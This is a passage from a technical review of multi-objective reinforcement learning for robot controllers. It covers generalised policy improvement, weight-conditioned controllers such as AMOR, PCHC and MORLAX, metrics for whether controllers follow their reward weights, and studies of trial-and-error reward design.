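$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier than before brings no further gain.

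The methods adjust for differences in reward scale at different points. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues multiply the reward terms by fixed factors before training and normalise only the combined advantage. In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) normalise the objectives' advantages separately before adding them, much as GDPO does for language models. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) rescale each group of rewards by its own running statistics. A weight of 0.5 on energy therefore doesn't mean the same thing in all three controllers.

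Training covers only the weights that the algorithm samples, so the network has to generalise to the others. Kubo and colleagues point out that earlier single-network methods typically assume that the policy changes smoothly with the weights, without checking that it does. The optimal policy can jump from one gait to another at a threshold, so a network that blends neighbouring weightings may be only approximately optimal near that threshold.

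### Reusing stored policies

The other main approach keeps several ordinary policies and combines them when the weights change. For each policy, the designer stores the unweighted component values Q_i(s, a). *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows that these values are the policy's *successor features*, the term used in research on this method, when the features are the reward terms. The value of a stored policy π under new weights, Q_w^π(s, a), is the weighted sum of its component values.

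*Generalised policy improvement*, or GPI, computes this for every action and every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the list:

$$\pi_{\text{GPI}}(s) = \arg\max_a \max_{\pi} Q_w^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose a delivery robot must pass through two corridors and can go quickly or slowly in each. The table gives its rewards for speed and energy saving.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
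| First corridor | (6, 0) | (4, 5) |
| Second corridor | (6, 0) | (1, 2) |

The robot has two stored policies. One cares only about speed and always goes fast, earning (12, 0). The other cares only about energy and always goes slowly, earning (5, 7). With equal weights and no discounting, each is worth 6. At the first corridor, GPI compares four possibilities:

| Action now | Policy afterwards | Value vector | Total at equal weights |
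|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Always fast | (12, 0) | 6 |
| Slow | Always fast | (10, 5) | **7.5** |
| Fast | Always slow | (7, 2) | 4.5 |
| Slow | Always slow | (5, 7) | 6 |

The robot goes slowly. At the second corridor it compares again and goes fast, because 3 is more than 1.5. It earns 7.5, more than either stored policy, although nobody trained a policy for equal weights.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva credit Barreto and colleagues (2017) with a theorem that GPI never does worse than the best stored policy, from any state and for any weights. If the robot took the chosen action and then followed the stored policy with the highest predicted total, it would already match the best stored policy, and choosing again at each later step cannot make the result worse. The basic theorem assumes exact values, and a later version covers approximate ones.

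However, GPI doesn't always find the optimal policy. Suppose a better route required two turnings in a row that neither stored policy would take. After the first turning, both policies would leave the route, so neither policy's value would include the route's reward, and the robot might never start on it.

The result is guaranteed to be optimal if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. But then the robot could just follow the best stored policy, so GPI is more useful while the set is still incomplete.

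For an incomplete set, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva prove a limit on the loss. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,d$$

Here φ_max is the greatest length of a reward vector, and d is the greatest distance from any possible weights to the nearest weights with a stored policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a φ_max of 1 and a d of 0.1, the limit is 20 points. The return in such a task cannot exceed 100 points, so the guarantee is loose.

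### Which weights to train on next

*Optimistic linear support* builds a convex coverage set without trying a grid of weights. The highest total among the stored policies, plotted against the weights, is made of straight pieces, and two or more pieces meet at each *corner weight*. A theorem from 1988 shows that the largest possible gap between the stored policies and the true optimum lies at one of these corners, so the algorithm needs to check only the corner weights.

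The earlier example shows how it works. Its four gaits are a sprint (10, 0), a brisk walk (7, 6), a stroll (4, 7) and a near standstill (0, 10). Let w be the weight on speed.

- Training at w = 1 finds the sprint, and training at w = 0 finds the near standstill. Their totals cross at w = 0.5, where both are worth 5.
- The two runs show that no policy earns more than 10 on either objective. At w = 0.5, a new policy could therefore be worth at most 10, an improvement of 5. Training there finds the brisk walk, worth 6.5.
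- This creates corners at 4/11 and 2/3. The three runs together leave room for an improvement of at most 1.09 at 4/11 and 1.00 at 2/3, so the algorithm trains at 4/11 next. It finds nothing better there or at 2/3, and stops.

Five training runs are enough to establish that, for any weighting, the sprint, the brisk walk or the near standstill gets the highest total. The algorithm never finds the stroll, because no weighting makes it the best. If each run only comes within ε of the best total, the final set still contains a behaviour within ε of the best total for every weighting.

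Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva combined this search with GPI. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, GPI reproduced the entire convex coverage set from just three trained policies. They also tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm with four targets, using neural networks to estimate the values. It solved this task after training five policies, while the competing methods still fell short after three times as many further rounds.

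Like HRA and drQ, GPI has to search over actions, which is hard with continuous motor commands. Kubo and colleagues compared GPI-PD, a later method that builds on GPI, with two other methods on eight simulated tasks with continuous actions. They measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region of the objective plot that a set of policies dominates, relative to a fixed reference point. GPI-PD had an average rank of 3.00 out of 3, so it almost always came last. Only one of the two methods that ranked above it was the researchers' own.

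### AMOR: seven objectives for a dancing robot

The AMOR controllers imitate recorded human movements. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues trained one for a simulated humanoid and another for a two-legged robot with 20 joints, using about nine hours of recordings. Six of the seven objectives are for accuracy in the upper body, lower body, feet, hand and foot positions, body orientation and velocities. The seventh is for smoothness. The objectives conflict because a robot can't exactly reproduce a human's movements. Copying a fast dance precisely, for example, makes the motors jitter.

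In simulation, the researchers ran the humanoid with 8,192 random weightings on each of three motions: standing idle, walking and dancing. No weighting was worse than another on all seven objectives, so the controller had learned real trade-offs. But a set of uniformly mediocre policies could pass this test, because it compares the controller only with itself.

Equal weights produced much more jitter in a dance on the physical robot than in simulation, and raising the weight on smoothness reduced it. The researchers then had the robot perform a double pirouette, which they say an earlier fixed-weight controller could not do. The pirouette needed a high weight on velocity at first, to build up enough spin, and more weight on smoothness at the end. They found these settings by hand in about a day, while the robot was running. The pirouette is a convincing demonstration, but they give no success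 rate for it.

They also trained a second policy to choose the weights. It receives the robot's state and the movement to imitate, and outputs seven weights that sum to 1. The original controller stays frozen. The reward for the second policy comes from a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish simulated movement from recorded movement. This reward is higher when the discriminator classifies the robot's movement as recorded.

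The researchers tested this second policy only in simulation. Across 80,000 episodes of 30 seconds, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees, about 5 per cent lower than the 10.02 degrees with equal weights. But equal weights are a weak baseline, and a well-chosen constant weighting might have achieved the same, so this result doesn't establish that changing the weights during a movement helps.

The chosen weights can also help people inspect the controller. During walking, the second policy put weight on the feet, the lower body and smoothness, and the velocity weight rose briefly at the start of a spin. These weights show what the discriminator rewards at each moment, which its single score does not show. However, the weights can change even when the movement does not. When the discriminator was given 2 frames at a time instead of 30, the second policy put much more weight on velocity for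 the same walk.

### PCHC: standing up and walking

Li, Wang and colleagues trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on two tasks, each with two objectives whose weights can be adjusted. The many other rewards, such as those for natural movement, always count fully, so that the robot can't learn to ignore them under any setting of the weights.

Their actor contains five smaller networks, called experts, placed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a line between the two objectives. The weights determine how much each expert contributes to the action, and those nearest the requested trade-off contribute most. This gave a larger hypervolume on both tasks than having another network learn the mixture, although the gain on the getting-up task was under 3 per cent.

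In the fall-recovery task, the robot gets up from the floor while saving energy and resisting pushes. The researchers tested five weightings, each on 1,000 simulated robots. HoST is a controller with fixed weights.

| Weights (energy, robustness) | Average energy | Displacement after a mild push | Still standing after a strong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 463 J | 1.82 m | 62.2% |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 481 J | 1.73 m | 68.0% |
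| 0.5, 0.5 | 518 J | 1.62 m | 75.7% |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 583 J | 1.12 m | 92.0% |
| 0, 1 | 666 J | 0.75 m | 96.6% |
| HoST | 550 J | 1.69 m | 69.2% |

Li, Wang and colleagues write that several of their settings dominate HoST, but in this table only the equal weighting does, and only when energy is compared by overall average. HoST used less energy than the equal weighting both while getting up (745 J against 787 J) and while standing (468 J against 477 J). HoST's overall average is higher, probably because it spent more of the time getting up.

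In the simulated walking task, moving all the weight from stability to stride length increased the average stride from 0.42 to 0.79 metres and the robot's deviation from its path from 0.23 to 0.85 metres. The researchers also switched the weights from one extreme to the other in the middle of a simulated task, and the robot changed its behaviour without falling.

The real G1 showed the same contrasts. With all the weight on energy, it stood up gently but lost its balance when pushed. With all the weight on robustness, it worked harder and withstood the push. These demonstrations show the two extremes, without measurements or numbers of trials.

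### MO-Playground: six objectives in two hours

Training on many weightings takes a lot of simulated experience. Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, moved both the simulation and the learning onto a graphics processor, and used a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the parameters of another network. The weights go into the hypernetwork, and out comes a complete policy:

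$$\theta(w) = M f(w) + b$$

Here θ contains the policy's parameters, f(w) is a short list of features that the hypernetwork computes from the reward weights w, and M and b are learned. If f(w) has ten features, every policy's parameters are b plus the same ten changes, each scaled by one feature. The policy network can stay small because it has to represent only one trade-off at a time.

The researchers compared their algorithm, MORLAX, with AMOR's method and with HYPER-MORL, an older hypernetwork method that runs mostly on ordinary processors. For each of five simulated bodies, they measured how long each method took to reach the lowest of the three methods' final hypervolumes.

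| Body | MORLAX | AMOR's method | HYPER-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 144 s | 54 s | 4,955 s |
| Walker | 143 s | 1,420 s | 4,454 s |
| Ant | 506 s | 1,772 s | 13,339 s |
| Hopper | 53 s | 1,013 s | 12,728 s |
| Humanoid | 92 s | 1,365 s | 25,050 s |

AMOR's method was faster on the cheetah, which has simple objectives and doesn't easily fall over. MORLAX reached the largest final hypervolume on all five bodies, but on the cheetah its lead over AMOR's method was only 0.2 per cent.

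They then trained BRUCE, a humanoid with 16 motorised joints, on six objectives: following the commanded body motion, following reference joint positions, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy, and moving smoothly. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes. The published plots show 30,720 policies for a moderate walking speed. Policies that swung the arms walked faster and more efficiently than those that kept them rigid, although the designers had not written this relationship into the reward.

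All of this happened in simulation. BRUCE's two hours aren't directly comparable with AMOR's five days, because BRUCE learned to walk using a library of prepared gaits, while AMOR learned to imitate hours of varied movement.

### A quadruped that carries loose boxes

Namura and colleagues studied a more practical trade-off, using a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to carry two stacked boxes on a flat, rimless board over slopes, steps and rough ground. Fast walking can shake the boxes off, but a robot that moves too cautiously may not get over a step. They divided 23 reward terms into two groups, one for moving and one for protecting the load, and trained a controller called PAMORT that takes the reward weights as an input.

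Random weights caused a problem with the training course. Designers usually make the ground harder when a robot covers enough distance and easier when it doesn't. A robot with most of its weight on the load deliberately walks slowly, so this rule would treat good behaviour as failure. The researchers instead scored progress and load protection separately between 0 and 1, and combined them with the robot's own weights:

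$$c = c_{\text{move}}^{\,w_{\text{move}}} \times c_{\text{load}}^{\,w_{\text{load}}}$$

The terrain gets more difficult when c reaches 0.8 and easier when c falls to 0.5. Suppose a robot scores 0.5 for moving and 1 for the load. With a load weight of 0.9, c is 0.93 and the robot moves on to more difficult terrain. With a load weight of 0.1, c is 0.54 and the difficulty stays the same.

As in AMOR, a second policy then learned to set the frozen controller's weights, which it updates every 0.08 seconds. It has no camera or sensor for the boxes, and works from the robot's joint positions, tilt, rotation and recent history. During training in simulation, its reward depended on the boxes, so it could learn which patterns in these inputs tend to come before a slip. On one real climb over a 44 per cent slope, the weight on the load was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground,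 0.8 uphill and 0.9 downhill. These changes could mean that the policy detects the boxes' movement or that it merely responds to the slope.

The comparison controller has the same architecture and nearly the same reward terms, but its reward weights are fixed. Both controllers had trained only with two boxes.

| Successful trips | Fixed weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no boxes | 78.2% | 80.1% |
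| Simulation, one box | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Simulation, two boxes | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| Simulation, three boxes | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Real robot, two boxes | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| Real robot, three boxes | 70.0% | 82.5% |

The real robot made 80 trips with each controller, ten for each combination of four obstacles and two stacks. It succeeded 68 times with adapted weights and 54 times with fixed ones. If the trips were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2 per cent of the time. This is the strongest hardware evidence among the four projects, because the trial recorded successes and failures for both the adapted controller and a comparison controller.

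The gain may not come from changing the weights during a trip. In simulation, Namura and colleagues also identified the best constant weights for each terrain and number of boxes. With these, 73.8 per cent of trips succeeded on average, compared with 69.9 per cent with the adapted weights. The constant weights benefit somewhat from luck, because they were chosen after the results were known. Still, the main advantage of adaptation here seems to be that nobody has to search for the right weights before each trip.

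### What one general controller costs

A network trained for every weighting gets less training on any one of them. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues compared AMOR with a controller trained only for equal weights. The specialised controller improved faster and still scored higher on the equally weighted total at the end of training. They expect the gap to shrink with longer training, but they didn't test this.

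The other two comparisons found little loss. Li, Wang and colleagues trained separate humanoid controllers for particular weightings and report that their general controller performed about as well. Namura and colleagues trained four fixed-weight controllers with different weights on the load, and all four lay close to the general controller's range of trade-offs.

However, that general controller learned from twice as many simulated robots and used eight graphics processors instead of four. Since all the controllers trained for the same number of rounds, training it took about as much computation as training two specialised ones. A designer who already knows the right weights would do better to train for them directly. One who expects to try three or more weightings would use less computation with the general controller, and would save far more time if the weights need adjusting on the real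 robot.

### When there are many objectives

Random sampling covers the possible weights less well as the number of objectives grows. If an algorithm draws weights uniformly, a given objective receives more than half the total weight in 1 in 2 episodes when there are two objectives, but in only 1 in 64 when there are seven. A controller with seven objectives therefore gets little training on trade-offs that strongly favour one objective.

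Janwani and colleagues deal with this by reserving some of the simulated robots for the extremes, where one objective has all the weight. They also give many robots the same weights, and found that a few large groups with shared weights often worked better than thousands of separate weightings. They suggest that averaging over several robots makes each update less noisy. At the extremes, however, training can settle on a dominated policy, as it can whenever a weight is zero.

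Designers can also keep the number of weights small. The box-carrying robot has 23 reward terms but only two adjustable weights, so its user can't make its footsteps quieter without retraining it. The expert mixture in *PCHC* relies on a position along a single line, and Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly suits two objectives. Namura and colleagues warn that learning a wide range of good trade-offs becomes increasingly difficult with four or more objectives. AMOR and the simulated BRUCE work with six or seven, but only AMOR has run on a real robot.

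A controller can learn a wide range of behaviours and still have settings that aren't worth using. When Namura and colleagues tested 21 weightings in simulation, the eight with a load weight below 0.4 often dropped the boxes and scored worse on both objectives. Dropping a box ended the test but had not ended the training episodes, so at these settings the controller had learned to keep walking after a drop. *PROMO* (2026), which also concerns four-legged robots, examines whether learning a broad set of trade-offs makes the weights useful as controls once a robot is in service.

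## Checking how behaviour changes with the weights

A controller that receives the weights as an input may not follow them. It can learn one good gait and use it whatever the weights are, or respond to some weights and not to others. The scores in most papers wouldn't reveal this, because they measure the whole set of policies rather than how well each policy matches the weights that produced it. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether the usual scores can detect this failure.

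### What the usual scores measure

The earlier example had four gaits, with these totals for speed and energy saving: a sprint (10, 0), a brisk walk (7, 6), a stroll (4, 7) and a near standstill (0, 10).

*Hypervolume* is the most common score. With two objectives, it is the area jointly covered by rectangles drawn from a fixed reference point to each policy's point. If the reference point is (0, 0), the brisk walk alone covers 7 × 6 = 42. Adding the sprint and the near standstill leaves the area at 42, because one rectangle has no height and the other no width, so a robot with one gait scores the same as a robot with three. If the researcher moves the reference point to (−1, −1), the robot with one gait scores 56 and the robot with three scores 63. Hypervolume also favours policies in the middle of the plot.

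*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. It is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring returns, with each objective's returns sorted separately, divided by the number of policies minus one. For the sprint, brisk walk and near standstill, this gives (3² + 7² + 4² + 6²)/2 = 55. A lower score is supposed to be better because small gaps give the user a finer choice, but two almost identical gaits also score close to zero. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Wang and Herrmann, 2025) gives the example of a method that finds only two close points for a four-legged robot and gets a nearly perfect score.

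*Expected utility* averages the best available total over all weights:

$$\text{EU} = E_w\Big[\max_{v}\; w \cdot v\Big]$$

Here v runs over the value vectors in the set, and w · v is the weighted sum. The formula gives 7.73 for the same three gaits. It assumes that the robot always uses the best gait it has for the weights. Suppose a controller has learned the weights backwards, so that it sprints when the user asks it to save energy. It has the same three gaits, so it still scores 7.73, and its hypervolume and sparsity don't change either. But the user gets only 3.18 on average, while a robot that always walks briskly would give the user 6.5.

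*Cosine similarity* compares the weights with the returns they produce:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the returns are in the same proportion as the weights. At speed weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the correct controller averages 0.98 and the backwards one 0.49, but the robot that always walks briskly still gets 0.90. The wrong gait can also score higher than the right one. At a speed weight of 0.7, the sprint has the higher total (7.0 against 6.7), but the brisk walk has the higher cosine similarity (0.95 against 0.92).

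### Three games and thirty weightings

De las Heras Molins and colleagues extended a fast training library to handle several rewards at once, which let them use more complex tasks than most earlier work had. They chose a version of Snake in which many snakes compete for food, a battle game between two teams of five, and Tetris. Each game had three objectives.

The researchers compared three kinds of controller. The first used ordinary PPO, trained on the unweighted sum of the rewards. The second used multi-objective PPO, which draws new weights during training, but its networks never received the weights. The third used the same method and its networks received the weights, so it was the only kind a user could control. The researchers trained 30 controllers of each kind per game, with different random seeds, and selected the best runs by success at the game and by return at equal weights.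 They then tested the third kind at 30 evenly spaced weightings.

| Game | Controller | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | Ordinary PPO | 1.33 | 0.4 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| | Multi-objective, no weights input | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| | Multi-objective, weights input | 0.37 | 7.2 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
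| | Multi-objective, no weights input | 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| | Multi-objective, weights input | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.13 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| | Multi-objective, no weights input | 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| | Multi-objective, weights input | 0.43 | 23.4 | 5.82 | 0.72 |

In the battle game and Snake, ordinary PPO had the largest hypervolume and the highest expected utility, even though it can't respond to weights. Sparsity was the only metric that distinguished the controllable version in every game, and that version had the worst sparsity score each time.

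The usual scores work better for comparing the two multi-objective versions, which differ only in whether the networks receive the weights. The version that receives them was ahead on hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity in all three games. The scores failed mainly because they do not separate how well a controller plays from how well it follows the weights, and ordinary PPO played better in two of the games.

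The battle game also shows that a user may not need to adjust the weights. The researchers rescaled the returns to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 below the worst, so the hypervolume could be at most 1.1³, or 1.331. Ordinary PPO reached 1.330. Its single policy must therefore have nearly matched the best return any controller achieved on each of the three objectives, so a user would gain little by changing the weights. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* that how much the best policy varies with the weights depends crucially on how strongly the objectives conflict.

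### Matching each weight with its own return

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define *controllability* as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the intended changes in behaviour. To measure it, they use Spearman's rank correlation, separately for each objective d:

$$\rho^d = \frac{\text{cov}\big(R(W^d),\,R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\;\sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

W^d lists the weights that the controller received for objective d, V^d lists the returns it earned on that objective, and R replaces each number with its rank. The result ranges from −1, if the return always falls as the weight rises, to 1, if the return always rises with the weight.

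Suppose we test a robot at speed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With exactly optimal training, its speed totals are 0, 0, 7, 10 and 10, and the rank correlation between weight and speed total is 0.95. The correlation is below 1 because the best gait is the same at 0.1 and 0.3, and again at 0.7 and 0.9. The backwards controller has a correlation of −0.95. For the robot that always walks briskly, the correlation is undefined because its speed total doesn't vary.

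| Game | Objective | Size of reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0 to 1 | 0.874 |
| | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.733 |
| | Rotating pieces | 0.01 | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | −1 per death | 0.959 |
| | Eating food | 0.1 | −0.160 |
| | Eating dead snakes | 0.01 | −0.655 |
| Battle game | Gaining experience | 0.00169 | 0.737 |
| | Avoiding death | −1 per death | 0.520 |
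| | Destroying towers | 4.53 | 0.056 |

All the values except −0.160 and 0.056 are statistically significant (p < .001). The Tetris controller therefore follows all three weights fairly well, while the Snake controller follows one very well and responds to another in the opposite direction. The three values for Snake average 0.05, so reporting only the average would hide these opposite responses.

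In Tetris, the researchers also moved all the weight to rotation halfway through a game, and the controller soon rotated pieces much more often. This was a single game, but the effect was visible in the play as well as in the returns.

Rank correlation doesn't measure how large a change is. If a robot's speed rose steadily from 7.00 to 7.01 as its weight went from 0 to 1, the correlation would be 1, but the user would notice no difference, so it makes sense to report the range of returns too. The published correlations also come from runs selected for good play, so they don't show how well a typical run follows its weights.

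### When a return should rise with its weight

Designers who use rank correlation assume that putting more weight on an objective should raise the return on that objective. Even for an exactly optimal controller, this is guaranteed only if the other weights keep the same ratios to one another. If a designer tested only weightings on the line between the two in the earlier stability example, the correlation between speed's weight and its return would be negative even for an optimal controller.

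An even spread of weightings largely removes this problem. If the ratio between the weights on food and death in Snake is fixed, an exactly optimal controller can't earn less from eating dead snakes as the weight on them rises. This holds for every ratio, so if each level of the dead-snake weight comes with the same mix of ratios, the average return can't fall either, and the rank correlation can't be negative. Weights drawn uniformly at random meet this condition. Thirty evenly spaced weightings meet it only approximately, so the −0.160 for food could be due to the particular weightings sampled. But conflict between objectives alone can't easily explain −0.655.

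Imperfect training is one likely explanation. The reward for eating part of a dead snake is a tenth of the reward for food and a hundredth the size of the penalty for a death, so the controller gets a weak signal about it under most weightings. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design.

The game may also be responsible, because the guarantee covers one controller in fixed surroundings. The Snake environment has 256 snakes. If they all receive the same weights, changing the weights also changes how the other snakes behave, how many of them die, and how long each one survives to eat the remains of the dead.

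A designer could separate these explanations with two further tests. In the first, the designer varies only the weight on dead snakes and keeps the ratio of the other two weights fixed. In the second, the designer trains a new controller only for a high weight on dead snakes. If this controller eats more dead snakes than the general controller does at the same weights, the general controller has learned that weighting badly.

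A correlation near zero can have a harmless cause. The tower reward in the battle game is so large that destroying towers may be worthwhile at almost any weight. The return would then stay nearly constant as the weight changes, so the ranks would reflect little more than chance. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that some objectives level off once their weight passes a certain point.

### Grouping policies by what they do

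Two policies can earn similar returns in different ways, and neither the returns nor their correlation with the weights shows this. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore group policies by their behaviour as well as their value vectors. Their method takes a finished set of policies and works as follows:

1. Run each policy several times to estimate its value vector.
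2. Run it 50 more times and use HIGHLIGHTS, the program from Septon and colleagues' user studies, to pick out the five states with the largest gap between the highest and lowest Q-value.
3. Calculate how far apart every two policies are, once by their value vectors and once by their five states.
4. Search for groupings that work well by both measures.

The search scores a grouping with the *silhouette index*. If a is a policy's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the policy's index is (b − a)/max(a, b). A policy with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. The search returns several groupings, some more clearly separated by value and others by behaviour.

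Osika and colleagues examined one task in detail, a car on a highway with rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and keeping right. They tried 1,000 weightings and kept the 12 policies that no other policy dominated. All 12 avoided collisions, so the remaining choice was between speed and keeping right. When the policies were grouped by value and then by behaviour, the two groupings matched about as closely as expected by chance.

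Three fast policies had similar value vectors, but videos showed that two of them overtook readily while the third kept a large distance from the car in front. This difference would matter to a buyer choosing between the cars.

The low agreement is weaker evidence than the videos, because agreement would also be close to chance if the five states described behaviour poorly. The description includes states but not actions, so two cars that react differently in the same five situations would have the same description. Osika and colleagues have not tested the method with users and call user studies a critical next step.

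### Leaving out one kind of behaviour

Grouping shows that policies differ, but not which behaviour produces a given trade-off. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, address this by removing one kind of behaviour at a time. They start from a trained weight-conditioned controller and one setting of the weights:

1. Record 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with 5 per cent random actions.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 20 steps, and use the controller's own network to turn each stretch into a list of numbers.
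3. Sort similar stretches into clusters.
4. Train a new policy to imitate the complete recordings, and then one more policy for each cluster, with that cluster left out.
5. Compare the returns.

For objective i, the relative change is the return of the policy trained on everything minus the return of the policy trained without the cluster, divided by the first:

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{\text{without}}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}$$

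With two objectives, a cluster's influence on the trade-off is |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR²|. It is large when leaving the cluster out helps one objective and harms the other. (The printed formula has ΔR¹ in both places, but the results for two of the three robots fit the version with ΔR².)

The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with equal weights on speed and energy saving.

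| Recordings used for training | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

On video, cluster 0 consists of short, slow hops, and clusters 1 and 2 of longer, faster strides. Removing the hops made the robot faster and less efficient, and removing cluster 2 did the opposite, as expected. But removing cluster 1 also raised the speed by 24 per cent, which doesn't fit with its strides being fast. In their discussion, Rajapakse and colleagues describe the opposite effects of removing the hops, which contradicts their table.

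The HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights that the formula requires. The highest is printed as 0.488 but should be 0.244, which is lower than the highest score for a swimming robot, 0.363.

Every comparison relies on the new policy being a good copy of the original controller. With equal weights, the swimmer's copy was 23 per cent slower than the original. Leaving out one of the clusters made the copy 26 per cent faster, but an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from copying error, and the tables don't report the spread across repeated training runs.

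The replayed training log of Irfan and colleagues linked a car's choices to events in its own training. TREX instead uses recordings from a controller that has already learned, so it can show which movements produce the controller's trade-off, but not which experiences led it to learn them. Removing one cluster at a time can also miss combinations, for example when either of two kinds of stride would be enough for speed. Zhang and colleagues propose an attribution method that estimates how sets of trajectories affect learning on other trajectories, including when they strengthen or counteract each other.

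### From parameters to trade-offs

Xia and colleagues look for a link between the weights and the numbers inside the network. They call it the *parameter-performance relationship*. If θ stands for all of a policy's parameters and V(θ) for its value vector, a small change Δθ should produce a predictable change in value:

$$V(\theta + \Delta\theta) - V(\theta) = h(\theta, \Delta\theta)$$

As written, this holds for any policy, since h can be defined as the difference. The further condition that h changes smoothly is the useful part, because it prevents a small step in the parameters from causing a large jump in the returns. Xia and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the change, but this limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that term is 10,000, so the proof alone doesn't guarantee small changes in practice.

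They first checked the idea on a simulated swimmer. They trained two policies separately under different weights, then briefly continued training the first under the second's weights. The first policy's parameters barely changed, but its returns moved close to those of the second policy, whose parameters were very different. Similar trade-offs can therefore come from very different parameters, and a direction in the parameters is meaningful only near the policy where it was measured.

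Their method, LLE-MORL, uses such directions to produce many policies cheaply:

1. Train a few base policies under evenly spaced weights.
2. Briefly retrain each one under slightly different weights, and record how its parameters change. With d objectives, do this d − 1 times.
3. Add multiples of these changes to the base policy's parameters, which takes no training.
4. Test the resulting policies and keep those that no other policy dominates.
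5. Train each of these briefly under its matching weights.

Suppose the base policy has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and retraining at 0.6 and 0.4 raises one of its parameters from 1.0 to 1.2. Doubling the parameter change gives 1.4, which corresponds to weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

In the longer training runs on five simulated tasks with two or three objectives, LLE-MORL reached a hypervolume 11 to 46 per cent larger than the best of four competing methods. Without the final training step, the lead was still 10 to 40 per cent, so most of it came from extending the base policies. The advantage in expected utility was less clear, because MORL/D, one of the competing methods, scored slightly higher on both tasks with three objectives, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

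The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of objectives. With ten multiples per direction, each base policy yields 10 candidates for two objectives, 100 for three and a million for seven. The theory also assumes a smooth Pareto front, but a robot's best gait can change abruptly at a threshold. Xia and colleagues accept that the front may consist of separate pieces, and show a case where brief retraining moved a policy from one piece to another.

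The paper calls the method interpretable because a direction in the parameters corresponds to a trade-off. A designer can therefore see which change makes the robot faster, but not whether the robot takes longer strides or more of them. The three reported scores, hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility, also don't measure whether each policy suits its matching weights. A rank correlation between those weights and the returns would test this more directly.

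## How the weights are set, and what can replace a fixed sum

Designers usually set weights by trial and error. They train a controller, watch what it does, change the reward and train again until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind. They object that it leaves trade-offs to engineers when other people should make them, that it requires retraining whenever those people change their minds, that some preferences don't fit a weighted sum, and that it makes decisions harder to explain. After many rounds of adjustment, a designer may have settled on a weight of 0.3 for energy because it reflects how much someone values energy, or only because training failed at 0.4.

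### What happens when experts tune by hand

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then studied the consequences in a small game called Hungry Thirsty, in which a controller spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

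A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. This is equivalent to four on-off reward terms with adjustable weights. Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfit* if it beats an alternative under the algorithm and settings used to tune it, but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

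In one study, researchers used Q-learning to train controllers with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by score. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate changed the ranking almost completely, with a rank correlation between settings of only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Random differences between runs also lower these figures, since each score was an average of only ten runs.

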